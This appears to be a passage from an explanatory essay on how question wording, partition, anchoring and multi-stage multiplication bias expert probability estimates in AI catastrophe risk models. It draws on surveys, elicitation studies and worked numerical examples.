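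The pull may arise because people estimate probabilities from a small number of cases they remember or imagine. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a model of that process, assumes that people start with no reason to favour any possibility, and therefore predicts a stronger pull when they have fewer cases to go on. The arithmetic is like adding one extra case to every branch before counting. Someone who thinks of eight cases, one of which fits the branch being judged, would say 20% (2 out of 10) when there are two branches and about 15% (2 out of 13) when there are five. Someone who thinks of 80 cases, ten of which fit, would say about 13% with either number of branches.

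### The hottest day of the week

The wording of a question can suggest branches even when none are written down. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich changed how people divided up the possibilities by rephrasing a question. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities (it will be or it won't) and an equal share of 1/2 for each. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, and an equal share of 1/7.

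Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, collected the original results and repeated most of the experiments. In the original, the weather question was one of three, along with questions about a women's lacrosse league and the stocks on the Dow Jones index. When the wording suggested the full list of possibilities, 49% of answers matched the probability given by treating every item on the list as equally likely, compared with 19% when the wording suggested a yes-or-no question.

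A phrase like "the hottest day will be Sunday" might lower estimates just by making an event sound unlikely. To test this, Fox and Rottenstreich asked whether the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so thinking of the full list should raise the answer. The average rose from 61% with the yes-or-no wording to 72%, very close to 5/7.

The wording of the question shifted people's answers even when they had relevant information. In another study, participants learned that a company would make job offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, and read part of a mostly favourable recommendation letter for one of them, K.T. The median estimate of K.T.'s chances was 40% when the question suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested a comparison with all the applicants. In the last study, people chose between a sure $10 and a bet that paid $50 if one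 particular stock had the best day of the 30 in the Dow. The bet was taken by 23% of people when the wording suggested two possibilities and by 11% when it suggested a comparison with all the stocks.

These experiments were small, with 42 to 144 people each. Ding and Feldman preregistered their plan, publishing it before they collected data, and recruited 603 Americans online. Each person answered all the questions in random order and saw only one of the two types of wording. Ding and Feldman replaced the stock and the lacrosse team because the original stock had left the index and the original team had left the league.

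| Question | Yes-or-no wording | Full-list wording | Outcome of the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 24% | 15% | Succeeded, with a smaller effect |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse scoring title | 20% | 15% | Succeeded on the main test, but the averages did not clearly differ |
| IBM has the best day on the Dow | 10% | 5% | Failed |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | Succeeded, with a smaller effect |
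| K.T. gets a job offer | 70% | 50% | Succeeded, with an effect of similar size |
| Share of people who bet on IBM | 21% | 24% | Failed |

The first five rows show median estimates. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, which seems fair, but the effect was often small. Averages differed by about 12 points for the job offer, 10 for the weekday question, 5 for the hottest day and less than 3 for the other two. People also did not simply adopt the share the wording suggested. Among those asked the yes-or-no question about Sunday, 19% answered close to 1/2 and 34% close to 1/7.

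The design may also have weakened the effect. After each probability question, participants estimated the chance that the event would *not* happen, so even those with the full-list wording had to think about a yes-or-no split. People who answered the IBM question first showed a larger difference, 22% on average compared with 14%. That result met Ding and Feldman's strict threshold on one statistical test but not on another, so it is only a hint. The failed bet is harder to interpret, because Fox and Rottenstreich paid some participants according to their choices and Ding and Feldman did not. Still, it makes the evidence for an effect on decisions weaker than the evidence for one on stated probabilities.

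### What knowledge and training change

If people fall back on equal shares because they don't know enough, the effect should shrink as they learn more. Fox and Clemen found that it did in two of their five studies. Their last study tested top experts in decision analysis, many of whose clients rely on this kind of elicitation, and found that they were susceptible too. Knowing how to elicit probabilities evidently does not reduce the effect as knowing the subject does.

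In the two studies of *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained people still showed partition dependence when they gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. A person who knows nothing about an event could avoid it by answering 0% to 100%, however many branches the question has.

Researchers have also found partition dependence in people who handle uncertainty for a living. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, lists attorneys, restaurant managers, options traders and professional forecasters (the last from Sonnemann and colleagues, 2013). The options traders made consistent choices when they knew the odds, and their choices depended on the partition only when they had to judge the probabilities themselves. Market prices need not reflect these individual errors, however, because other traders can profit by correcting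 them.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe seem especially prone to this bias. Experts may know a great deal about AI systems, but with no past catastrophes to learn from, they lack much of the knowledge that would move their answers away from equal shares. Many surveys also use an online form, with no interviewer to notice when the form's structure influences the answers. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) models an answer in such a survey as a mixture of the expert's underlying probability, equal shares and the expert's answers to earlier questions.

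### Equal shares and the car tree

Fox and Clemen explain the car experiment differently. The full tree has seven branches, so each branch's equal share is 1/7. On the pruned tree, "other" covers four of the original branches, whose equal shares add up to 4/7, but it is now one branch of four, so its equal share is only 1/4. People would therefore give "other" too low a probability even if they remembered every cause. Fox and Clemen argue that availability, ambiguity and demand effects (people giving the answer they think the experimenter wants) cannot fully explain partition dependence.

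But a pull toward equal shares cannot fully explain the car tree results. In the weighted average, every branch gets at least w/n, however unlikely it seems. People who saw the full tree gave mischief 5.1%, so w averaged at most about 0.36. If the pull was equally strong on both trees, it would leave "other" at most 11 or 12 points short on the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, but the actual shortfall was 33 points. For the mechanics, who gave mischief 2.5%, the pull could account for at most 6 of the 23 missing points. Most of the shortfall therefore probably comes from people not thinking of the missing causes, as Russo and Kolzow's results suggest.

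Support theory, in which each description has its own strength of evidence, also predicts that splitting a branch will raise its total, but it differs from the equal-share account on the size of the increase. If the analyst splits one branch of a seven-branch tree in two, equal shares with w at 0.25 add about 2.7 points to that branch's total, whether it is the battery or mischief. In support theory, the gain depends on how much evidence people had overlooked, so splitting a branch whose contents everybody already had in mind might add nothing.

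The accounts also differ on branches that the analyst leaves unchanged. In support theory, the ratio between two such branches stays the same whatever else is on the diagram, because their descriptions haven't changed. If answers are pulled toward equal shares, the ratio should move toward one when there are fewer branches, because each equal share is then larger. The car data contain an example of each pattern. Battery problems were 1.37 times as common as fuel problems in the full-tree answers and 1.40 times as common on one pruned tree, as support theory predicts. Starting problems were 1.35 times as common as ignition problems on the full tree but only 1.04 times as common on the other pruned tree, which looks like a pull toward equality. With fewer than 30 people per pruned tree, neither comparison is strong evidence.

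Some of the experiments on unpacking fit only one of the two accounts. Death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" is still a single event, so naming the examples does not change n and equal shares predict no effect, but people's answers changed. Support theory alone, however, gives no reason to expect an answer near 1/7 from one wording of the hottest-day question, since both wordings name only Sunday. People probably overlook or underweight what a question does not name, and also spread their answers across what it does name.

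### A formula that recovers the underlying belief

In Suleymanov's model, a person wants to report something close to their real belief but also prefers to stay noncommittal. The reported probabilities are those that minimise:

λ × D(report, belief) + (1 − λ) × D(report, equal shares)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ is the weight on honesty about the belief. Suleymanov first writes the second term as a preference for high entropy, which means probability spread as evenly as possible, and then shows that this amounts to the same thing. The solution is simple:

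reported P(A) = belief(A)^λ / (sum of belief^λ over all branches)

When λ is 1, people report exactly what they believe. When λ is 0, every branch gets an equal share, and when λ is above 1, people exaggerate the differences between branches. If λ is constant and at most 1, the model is a version of support theory in which the support for an event is the belief raised to the power λ.

For a belief of 10%, Suleymanov's formula with λ at 0.7 gives 17.7% in a two-branch question and 12.4% in a five-branch one where the other four branches are equally likely, close to the weighted average's 20% and 12.5%. The formulas differ much more for rare events. Someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance would answer about 12.6% to a yes-or-no question according to the weighted average with w at 0.25, but only 0.8% according to Suleymanov's formula, which is still eight times the belief. An answer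 of 1% to such a question contradicts the weighted average unless the person's w is much lower than 0.25. Suleymanov's formula therefore looks more realistic for estimates of catastrophe, where some experts give very low numbers.

Suleymanov tested the model on an earlier experiment in which people estimated how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. This is a good test because the right answers are known and no outcome is obscure. Some questions listed all eleven results, while others grouped them into five or three ranges or asked about one result at a time. Among 308 students at Berkeley, the single value of λ that fit best was 0.69. Among 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh it was 0.23, so their answers were much closer to equal shares.

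For the Berkeley students, the formula worked well when the question concerned one result at a time. It reduced the typical error to 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 if one assumes that people report the true probabilities. It made almost no difference for the full list of eleven results. For the ranges, a single λ worked badly. When students divided 100% among 0–4 heads, exactly 5, and 6–10, their average answers were within about half a point of one third each, although exactly 5 has a true probability of only 24.6%. With five ranges, the best λ was 2.17, which means that students exaggerated the differences in probability. Suleymanov suggests that they felt very confident that five heads was the most likely result. But the true probabilities of the five ranges all lie between 17% and 25%, so a pull toward 20% would have been hard to see, and another bias could easily have hidden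 it.

Letting λ vary with the partition fits much better, but with two branches, some value of λ can match almost any answer exactly, so a good fit to one such question is no evidence for the model. A more convincing test used one λ for all eleven yes-or-no questions. Suleymanov inferred the students' underlying beliefs from the answers. These beliefs were close to the truth, except that they put too much weight on five heads and on extreme results. They predicted the answers to the other questions better than the true probabilities did.

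The experiment also shows why it matters whether answers must add up to 100%. Suleymanov suggests that people who aren't told to make their answers add up treat each branch as its own yes-or-no question, with an equal share of one half. With λ at 0.7, a person who knew the true coin probabilities would give the eleven results a total of about 156%. This could partly explain why the heart attack estimates totalled 164%.

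### Causes that an AI risk model leaves out

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: 3% through deliberate misuse, 3% through loss of control and 4% through causes that the analyst has not named. The table applies Suleymanov's formula to this belief, with λ at 0.7, for several diagrams. In each case the answers have to add up to 100%. (The value comes from students thinking about coins, so the size of the differences is only illustrative.)

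| Branches on the diagram | Total for catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 17.7% |
| Misuse; loss of control; any other catastrophe; no catastrophe | 23.0% |
| Misuse; loss of control; no catastrophe | 15.6% |
| Catastrophe; three equally likely kinds of good outcome | 13.4% |

The third diagram has no residual branch, and the calculation assumes that the forecaster forgets the unnamed causes, as most people seem to have done with the pruned car tree. The total is more than seven points lower than in the second diagram, but the estimate for misuse rises from 7.1% to 7.8% because fewer branches share the 100%. Removing the residual branch can therefore make every named danger look larger while making the total risk look smaller. A forecaster who remembered the unnamed causes and split them evenly between misuse and loss of control would give a total of 20.9%.

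The effect of omitting causes depends on what the model is for. If a survey asks what share of AI catastrophes each pathway would account for, the shares always add up to 100%, so the named causes get some of the share that belongs to the unnamed ones. A funder who divided a safety budget according to these shares would spend too much on the pathways the survey listed. If the model instead adds up separate probabilities for each pathway, the unnamed 4% is missing from the total, as air traffic control was from the three-pathway model of a national outage.

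A residual branch is better than none, but its probability is weak evidence of how complete the list is. People who saw the pruned car tree gave "other" 14%, which implies that the three named branches covered 86% of failures, but people who saw the full tree gave those branches only about 53%. Similarly, if experts give "all other causes" 5% in a model of AI catastrophe, they may have good reasons to think the list is nearly complete, or they may just not be thinking of what is missing. An analyst who fills in the 5% without asking anyone is no better placed, because they have spent even longer looking at the same diagram.

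Experts have overlooked important causes in older technologies too. Slovic and colleagues describe the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the electrical cables for several safety systems ran close together and one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. A tree with a separate branch for each cooling system could look complete and still omit a single cause that damages them all. A list of AI pathways could have the same gap if the systems involved share one underlying model.

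Naming more causes brings such possibilities to mind, but it also adds branches. If the forecaster's 10% were divided among ten named pathways of 1% each, with a single branch for no catastrophe, the formula would give a total of 30% for catastrophe. That is three times the forecaster's belief, even though the diagram omits nothing.

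## Default values, reference numbers and answer scales as anchors

Experts usually see some numbers in a risk model before they give their estimates. The model's author may have filled in provisional values or quoted a baseline risk, and the answer form may have a slider that ends at 10%. Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward such numbers. Unlike the pull toward equal shares, it doesn't depend on how many branches the diagram has. Changing only the number printed beside a branch can change the estimate for that branch.

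### A random number and an informative one

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic demonstration of anchoring in a 1974 article. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, even though the number was meaningless. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust it for what they know, but not far enough.

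The numbers in a risk model seldom come from a wheel. If a careful analyst has put 5% on a branch, a reader who would have said 20% has some reason to come down. A simple way to describe the result is:

revised estimate = a × displayed number + (1 − a) × own estimate

Here a is the weight on the displayed number, between 0 and 1. For the wheel, a should be 0. For a baseline computed from good records, it could reasonably be close to 1. A shift toward the displayed number can therefore be reasonable, and its size does not show whether people were learning from the number or anchoring on something irrelevant. An experimenter can separate the two by telling some people that the number came from months of research and others that a computer picked it at random, since any shift in the second group is a mistake.

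Experts may have good reason to move their answers toward the model author's estimate, but the shift can still mislead the analyst who collects them. Suppose three experts privately believe 2%, 10% and 30%, see the author's estimate of 10%, and each move halfway toward it. They now answer 6%, 10% and 20%, which is half the original spread. An analyst who treats these answers as three independent opinions will overestimate how much the experts agree, because the author's opinion is part of all three.

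### How far the slider goes

Some of the best recent evidence on experts comes from development economics. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) asked 106 researchers and practitioners to predict the results of up to three field experiments in Africa before any results were available. They predicted effects such as how much a teacher-training programme would raise test scores, in standard deviations, a unit that compares an effect with the normal variation between people. DellaVigna and colleagues randomly varied four features of the form.

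| Feature of the form | Average prediction in each version |
|---|---|
| Example given beforehand: 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.16 and 0.17 |
| Units: original units or standard deviations | 0.16 and 0.17 |
| Way of answering: typing or a slider | 0.16 and 0.17 |
| Ends of the slider: ±0.5 or ±1.0 | 0.12 and 0.21 |

Only the slider's endpoints affected people's predictions. The longer slider produced higher average predictions for all ten outcomes, although the difference was small for some, such as HIV testing (0.20 with the shorter slider and 0.23 with the longer one). This was not simply because the shorter slider cut off high answers, since only one person who used it chose the maximum.

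The averages are about 24% of the way from zero to the end of the short slider and 21% of the way along the long one. So people may have judged the effect to be modest and picked a point about a fifth of the way along, whatever number that point stood for. DellaVigna and colleagues leave open whether the ends of the slider anchored people or people took them as a hint about which effects were plausible. Following such a hint would be reasonable if the researchers had chosen the range from knowledge of similar experiments, but they had assigned it at random.

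Reassuringly, the example made no difference. A number on the page does not always pull answers toward it. This one may have been weak because the form presented it only as an illustration and, unlike the people watching the wheel, respondents did not have to compare the number with their own prediction.

If experts also choose positions on probability scales, the scale could strongly affect their answers. A quarter of the way along an ordinary scale from 0% to 100% is 25%. On a logarithmic scale from one in a million to certainty, where each equal step multiplies the probability by the same amount, the same position is about 1 in 32,000. Experts would probably notice a difference that large and correct for some of it, but DellaVigna and colleagues' respondents were also experts and could read the labels on their sliders.

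If a scale has no answers between 0% and 1%, a forecaster who believes a pathway has a 1 in 10,000 chance must either call it impossible or overstate it a hundredfold. If the model adds up ten such pathways, a cautious forecaster who chooses 1% for each will get a total of 10%, when their beliefs imply 0.1%.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in a survey about human extinction. The survey accompanied a 2022 tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

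The institute asked 912 college graduates similar questions, and their median answers were close to those of the tournament's participants. It then asked the same people again, this time showing them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It also asked for answers as "1 in X" instead of percentages. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the results in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

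| Median estimate for 2100 | First survey | With examples and "1 in X" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means fewer than 300. Any calculation of how much to spend on prevention would depend almost entirely on which form people had filled in.

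The survey cannot show how much of the fall came from the examples, because the answer format changed at the same time. People rarely see percentages far below 1%, while "1 in a million" is an everyday phrase for a remote chance. The same people also answered both forms, so some may have thought harder the second time or guessed that the institute wanted smaller numbers. A tendency to divide probability equally among the outcomes cannot explain the fall by itself, because both forms had the same two outcomes, extinction and no extinction.

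A later test isolates the effect of the examples somewhat better. The institute removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number that remained. Karger suggests that they may be badly calibrated or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the latter case, they were using the number almost as a word for "very low", and they took that number from the list.

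Karger gives an opposite example. When a *New York Times* podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, Khan first said that the job required optimism, then answered "maybe like 15%". Someone who considers 15% optimistic and someone who considers 1 in 30 million suitably low may differ less in their views about AI than in their numbers.

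The examples teach people how rare a one-in-a-million event is, but none of them is about AI. Learning the odds of dying from lightning gives someone no new reason to think that AI is safe, so the low answers may be no more accurate than the high ones. The low answers imply that extinction from AI is a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president, and it would be surprising if most people endorsed that comparison after thinking about it.

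When the interview appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity in the discussion below the institute's announcement, thought the effect on them would be smaller, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely. Another commenter replied that a fall of even a few orders of magnitude would still transform the estimates, which seems right. In a third exchange, commenters came up with a good way to separate the effect of the rare examples from the effect of the odds format. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see only fairly common events written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

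### Asking for a year or a probability

Two questions about the same forecast can get incompatible answers even when neither displays a misleading number. AI Impacts, a research group, has included such comparisons in its repeated surveys of AI researchers. In 2016 it asked some researchers in how many years there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 40 years. AI Impacts asked others how likely such machines were within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. If the format had made no difference, that answer would have been about 50%.

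Part of the reason may be that researchers who are asked when the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90% must name three dates, which makes it natural to assume that the technology will arrive. Researchers who are asked for probabilities for three fixed periods can give low numbers throughout. The periods may also work as anchors, since a list that ends at 40 years could make 40 years look like the distant future.

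This choice can directly change a risk model's result. If the first stage is "human-level AI arrives within 40 years", using 30% instead of 50% lowers the product of all the stages by 40%, whatever the later probabilities are.

AI Impacts found an even larger gap between tasks and occupations. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that, with both answer formats combined, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence in the 2016 survey was 45 years away. For machines outperforming humans at all jobs, it was 120 years away. Yet the wording made the two questions logically equivalent, because machines that can do every task can do those in every occupation. The gap persisted in the newer surveys, whose medians appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

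| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are now mostly of historical interest as forecasts, but the gap between them is harder to dismiss because the respondents were specialists answering questions about their own field. Anchoring does not obviously explain the gap. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of surgeons and judges, and so of laws, customers and habits, while "task" makes them think of something a machine could practise.

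Other researchers have also compared asking for years with asking for probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that used both formats but asked about a less demanding milestone, AI performing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The 2023 AI Impacts survey randomly assigned each respondent one format for all the timeline questions. Combining the two groups' answers gives a compromise between the formats but doesn't show which one comes closer to what researchers believe.

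### Calculators that come filled in

Some risk models are interactive calculators that multiply the probabilities visitors set for each stage. These calculators often open with their author's values already filled in. Suppose a calculator has four stages, each preset to 80%, and a visitor starting from an empty form would have given each stage 50%.

| What the visitor does | Total |
|---|---|
| Leaves every stage at 80% | 41% |
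| Changes one stage to 50% and leaves the others | 26% |
| Moves every stage halfway, to 65% | 18% |
| Starts from an empty form and enters 50% four times | 6% |

A visitor who moves every slider halfway makes a large correction at each stage but still ends up with almost three times the total they would have reached on their own. Low preset values would make the total too low.

Visitors who change only one stage create a different problem from anchoring. They may agree with the other three default values, defer to the author, or have run out of patience, and the total is the same in each case. If the site publishes the average of visitors' totals, it will report some of its author's beliefs as public opinion.

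An author's known views can also influence people even when the form is blank. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Rob Bensinger wondered whether respondents had given higher answers because they knew that the survey's author considered the risk high and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI. He doubted that this could produce an effect as large as the one in the data, and nobody had tested it. Reviewers who saw Joseph Carlsmith's own numbers before giving theirs may have been influenced in a similar way.

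### Seeing what other experts think

In the Delphi method, which risk analysts have used for decades, experts answer in several rounds and see one another's estimates between them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists this anonymised feedback among its core principles. The feedback lets experts learn from colleagues without knowing who is senior, but it also shows them new numbers that could act as anchors.

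The 2022 tournament suggests that reference numbers do not always influence people's estimates much. Participants received earlier expert estimates where these existed, and argued with teammates online for months. According to Karger, AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' median was therefore 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and about 8 times at the end. If people had anchored strongly on the estimates around them, the groups should have ended up much closer together. Karger is cautious about attributing the experts' change to the debate, because news about AI safety during the tournament could have reassured them.

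In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who objected that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. They were arguing about how much weight a displayed number deserves. If Ord had good reasons for his estimate, the expert was right to use it, but a panel of experts who all relied on the same book would provide little more information than the book.

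### What experts on AI cyberattacks saw before they answered

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have published unusually detailed accounts of how they elicit numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which they asked cybersecurity experts how AI would change the chance that a criminal group could build and deploy malware inside a large company. The experts looked at five hacking puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success with an AI system that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

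Before they answered, all the experts learned that professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. Several answers were clearly based on this figure. For the easiest puzzle, all seven experts' final estimates were between 25.5% and 30%, and one expert's first answer for the next puzzle was 25.1%. That expert must have started from 25% and judged that the AI system would add almost nothing, which is a reasonable answer to a question about how much AI adds.

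One expert also used the baseline as a clue about the attackers, writing that the easiest puzzle seemed to test skills that "an actor that has a 25% of success likely already has". The scenario left out many details, and participants asked how strong the company's defences were and how long the attackers had. Without those details, the 25% helped define the scenario. A baseline of 10% would have implied a less capable group or a better-defended company, so the experts could reasonably have changed more than their starting point.

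If the experts adjusted too little from 25%, they underestimated the effect of AI. But some participants reported a bias in the opposite direction. Because the puzzles came in order of difficulty, these participants felt inclined to raise their answer each time. The pilot had no group with a different baseline or order, so it cannot show how strong either bias was.

The experts, who worked in two groups, also saw their colleagues' answers before giving a final one. For the fourth puzzle, Murray and colleagues list first answers of 40%, 55% and 60% in one group, and 32% and 35% in the other. After discussion, the first group gave 55%, 60% and 60%, and both members of the second gave 33%. The answers within each group had moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages had grown from 18 percentage points to 25. The experts may have anchored on their colleagues' numbers, but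 the two groups had also heard different arguments. One group was impressed by the difficulty of the puzzles, while the other thought isolated puzzles were a poor guide to the messy work of building malware.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's larger project, which covers nine kinds of attack. For each, the researchers first used incident data, case studies and security companies' reports to model the risk without AI. One outside expert then reviewed the model. Nine other experts, of the 43 the researchers had approached, estimated the effect of AI for one of these models, in which a group of about ten criminals attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware.

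The model had ten factors, including the number of attackers, the chance of success at several steps and the damage per attack. The experts estimated each factor for AI systems at five levels of ability, which made 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters and went through the estimates again.

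The form gave the experts a baseline for each factor to start from, and Murray and colleagues say in their companion paper on the method that experts should also get as much context as possible, including base rates, incident reports and similar past cases. Some of this is unavoidable, since nobody can estimate how much AI adds to a risk without some idea of the baseline risk. To save effort, the researchers didn't ask about factors with baselines of 85% or more, and the model used those baselines unchanged.

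Murray and colleagues list anchoring among the limitations of the cyberattack models, but for the reviewers rather than the nine panellists. An expert who receives a finished baseline model may suggest only small corrections, even though they would have built a quite different model from scratch. Murray and colleagues propose having several experts build their own models and then agree on one, which would cost more. Anchoring matters more in a reviewer than in a panellist because everyone else starts from the baseline that the reviewer approves.

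One expert gave a value one third of the baseline, even though AI was supposed to help the attackers. Murray and colleagues suggest that this expert ignored the baseline. That may be true, but the expert could also have thought the baseline was far too high. Analysts who treat every large departure from the baseline as a mistake will tend to discard the answers that anchoring affected least.

Language models playing the role of cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for the other eight risk models. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* were divided about this practice, which is new and largely unvalidated but would help with the shortage and cost of human experts. On the ransomware model, where both kinds of panel answered, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Part of this agreement may come from the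 baselines, which were the same for both panels. Even with the same baselines, the language models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

As the puzzles got harder and the AI system more able, the human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily, while the language models' estimates sometimes fell. Murray and colleagues suggest that the human estimates may have risen smoothly partly because the experts saw all the puzzles at once.

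Nobody in either project tested a different baseline. Such a test is hard to run with human experts, because each can see the form for the first time only once. An analyst could easily run it with language models by giving the same panel baselines of 15%, 25% and 35% and measuring how much the answers shift. People might respond differently from the models, but the test would at least show how much the eight models' results depend on numbers the researchers supplied.

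## Multiplying many stages: how an estimate can be pushed down

When a model multiplies probabilities, modest errors at each stage can produce a large error in the result. A forecaster who answers 50% at each of six stages, when the right answer is 70%, gets 1.6% instead of 11.8%. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that estimates built this way tend to be too low, and called the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People now often make the same criticism of low estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Critics of his argument reply that the multiplication is valid and that good forecasters use it routinely.

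### Donald Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, as Yudkowsky recounts in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which made the chance of passing all six about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages and still had to collect the remaining delegates and win the party convention. At 50% each, those two stages would have given him a 25% chance of becoming the candidate, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave him 74%.

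Trump's win doesn't by itself make 2% a bad estimate, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, though still imperfect. Silver's 25% had to cover every way Trump might pass four stages, including very narrow ones. Traders in the markets knew how he had actually passed them and which rivals had dropped out. So a forecaster with excellent judgment could have said 50% for the last two stages in August and 74% in March.

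*We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes a post-mortem in which Silver agreed that 2% or 5% had been too low but wrote that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Six equal stages would each need a probability of about 68% to 73% to produce those higher figures. Setting each stage roughly 20 percentage points too low was therefore enough to make the total six to ten times too small.

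It is less clear that the stages caused the error. Silver attributed it to acting like a pundit and never building a proper statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees and adds that the data had pointed toward Trump for a long time. Someone who was sure for other reasons that Trump would lose might have said 2% without listing any stages. Silver also raised the figure fairly quickly, before any state had voted. It was about 5% a month later, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, and 12% or 13% by early January, according to Fortune (2016).

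Yudkowsky describes three errors that could make a multi-stage estimate too low. Forecasters may learn too little from the stages they are supposed to imagine as already passed, include stages that the outcome doesn't need, or give probabilities too close to 50%.

### Learning from the stages already passed

The chain rule uses the probability of each stage given that every earlier stage has happened. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead estimated how Trump, as he stood in August 2015, would do in the spring. A Trump who had already won a string of primaries would be a much stronger candidate, because those wins would show that the forecaster had misjudged the voters.

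Suppose that six safeguards stand between an AI system and a disaster, which happens only if all six fail. The forecaster thinks the developer is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing if the developer is careless and a 30% chance if the developer is careful. The probability of disaster is:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 26.6%

A forecaster who considers each safeguard on its own will give it a 60% chance of failing, the average of 90% and 30%. Multiplying six of these gives only a 4.7% chance that all six fail. The 60% is correct for each safeguard alone, but the forecaster should multiply the chances that each fails given that any earlier ones have failed. Once five have failed, the developer is almost certainly careless (99.6%), so the sixth should get about 90%.

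| Safeguard | Correct probability of failure, given that the earlier ones failed | Forecaster who updates halfway | Forecaster who never updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 75% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Third | 84% | 72% | 60% |
| Fourth | 87.9% | 73.9% | 60% |
| Fifth | 89.3% | 74.6% | 60% |
| Sixth | 89.8% | 74.9% | 60% |
| All six fail | 26.6% | 12.0% | 4.7% |

The forecaster in the third column knows that the probabilities should be conditional, but at each stage moves only halfway from 60% to the correct answer. The overall probability is still less than half of what it should be.

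Yudkowsky thinks this kind of partial updating is common, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than experiencing one. Three experiments by Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (*Updating*, 2012) give some support for this. They compared the probability people gave to an event while supposing that another event had happened with the probability they gave after learning that it had. The two should be equal for a coherent person, but supposing had less effect than learning.

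Yudkowsky's argument depends on this difference, but the experiments don't show which answer was wrong. If people overreact to real news, the probabilities they give when they only suppose the news is true could be about right. The experiments also didn't test long chains of stages, where the effect would matter most.

Updating too little lowers the total only if passing one stage makes the later ones more likely. Passing a stage can also make later ones less likely. For example, an AI system that has just caused a serious accident may be easier to shut down, because more people will want it shut down. A forecaster who forgets this will overestimate the chance that the system survives to cause a catastrophe.

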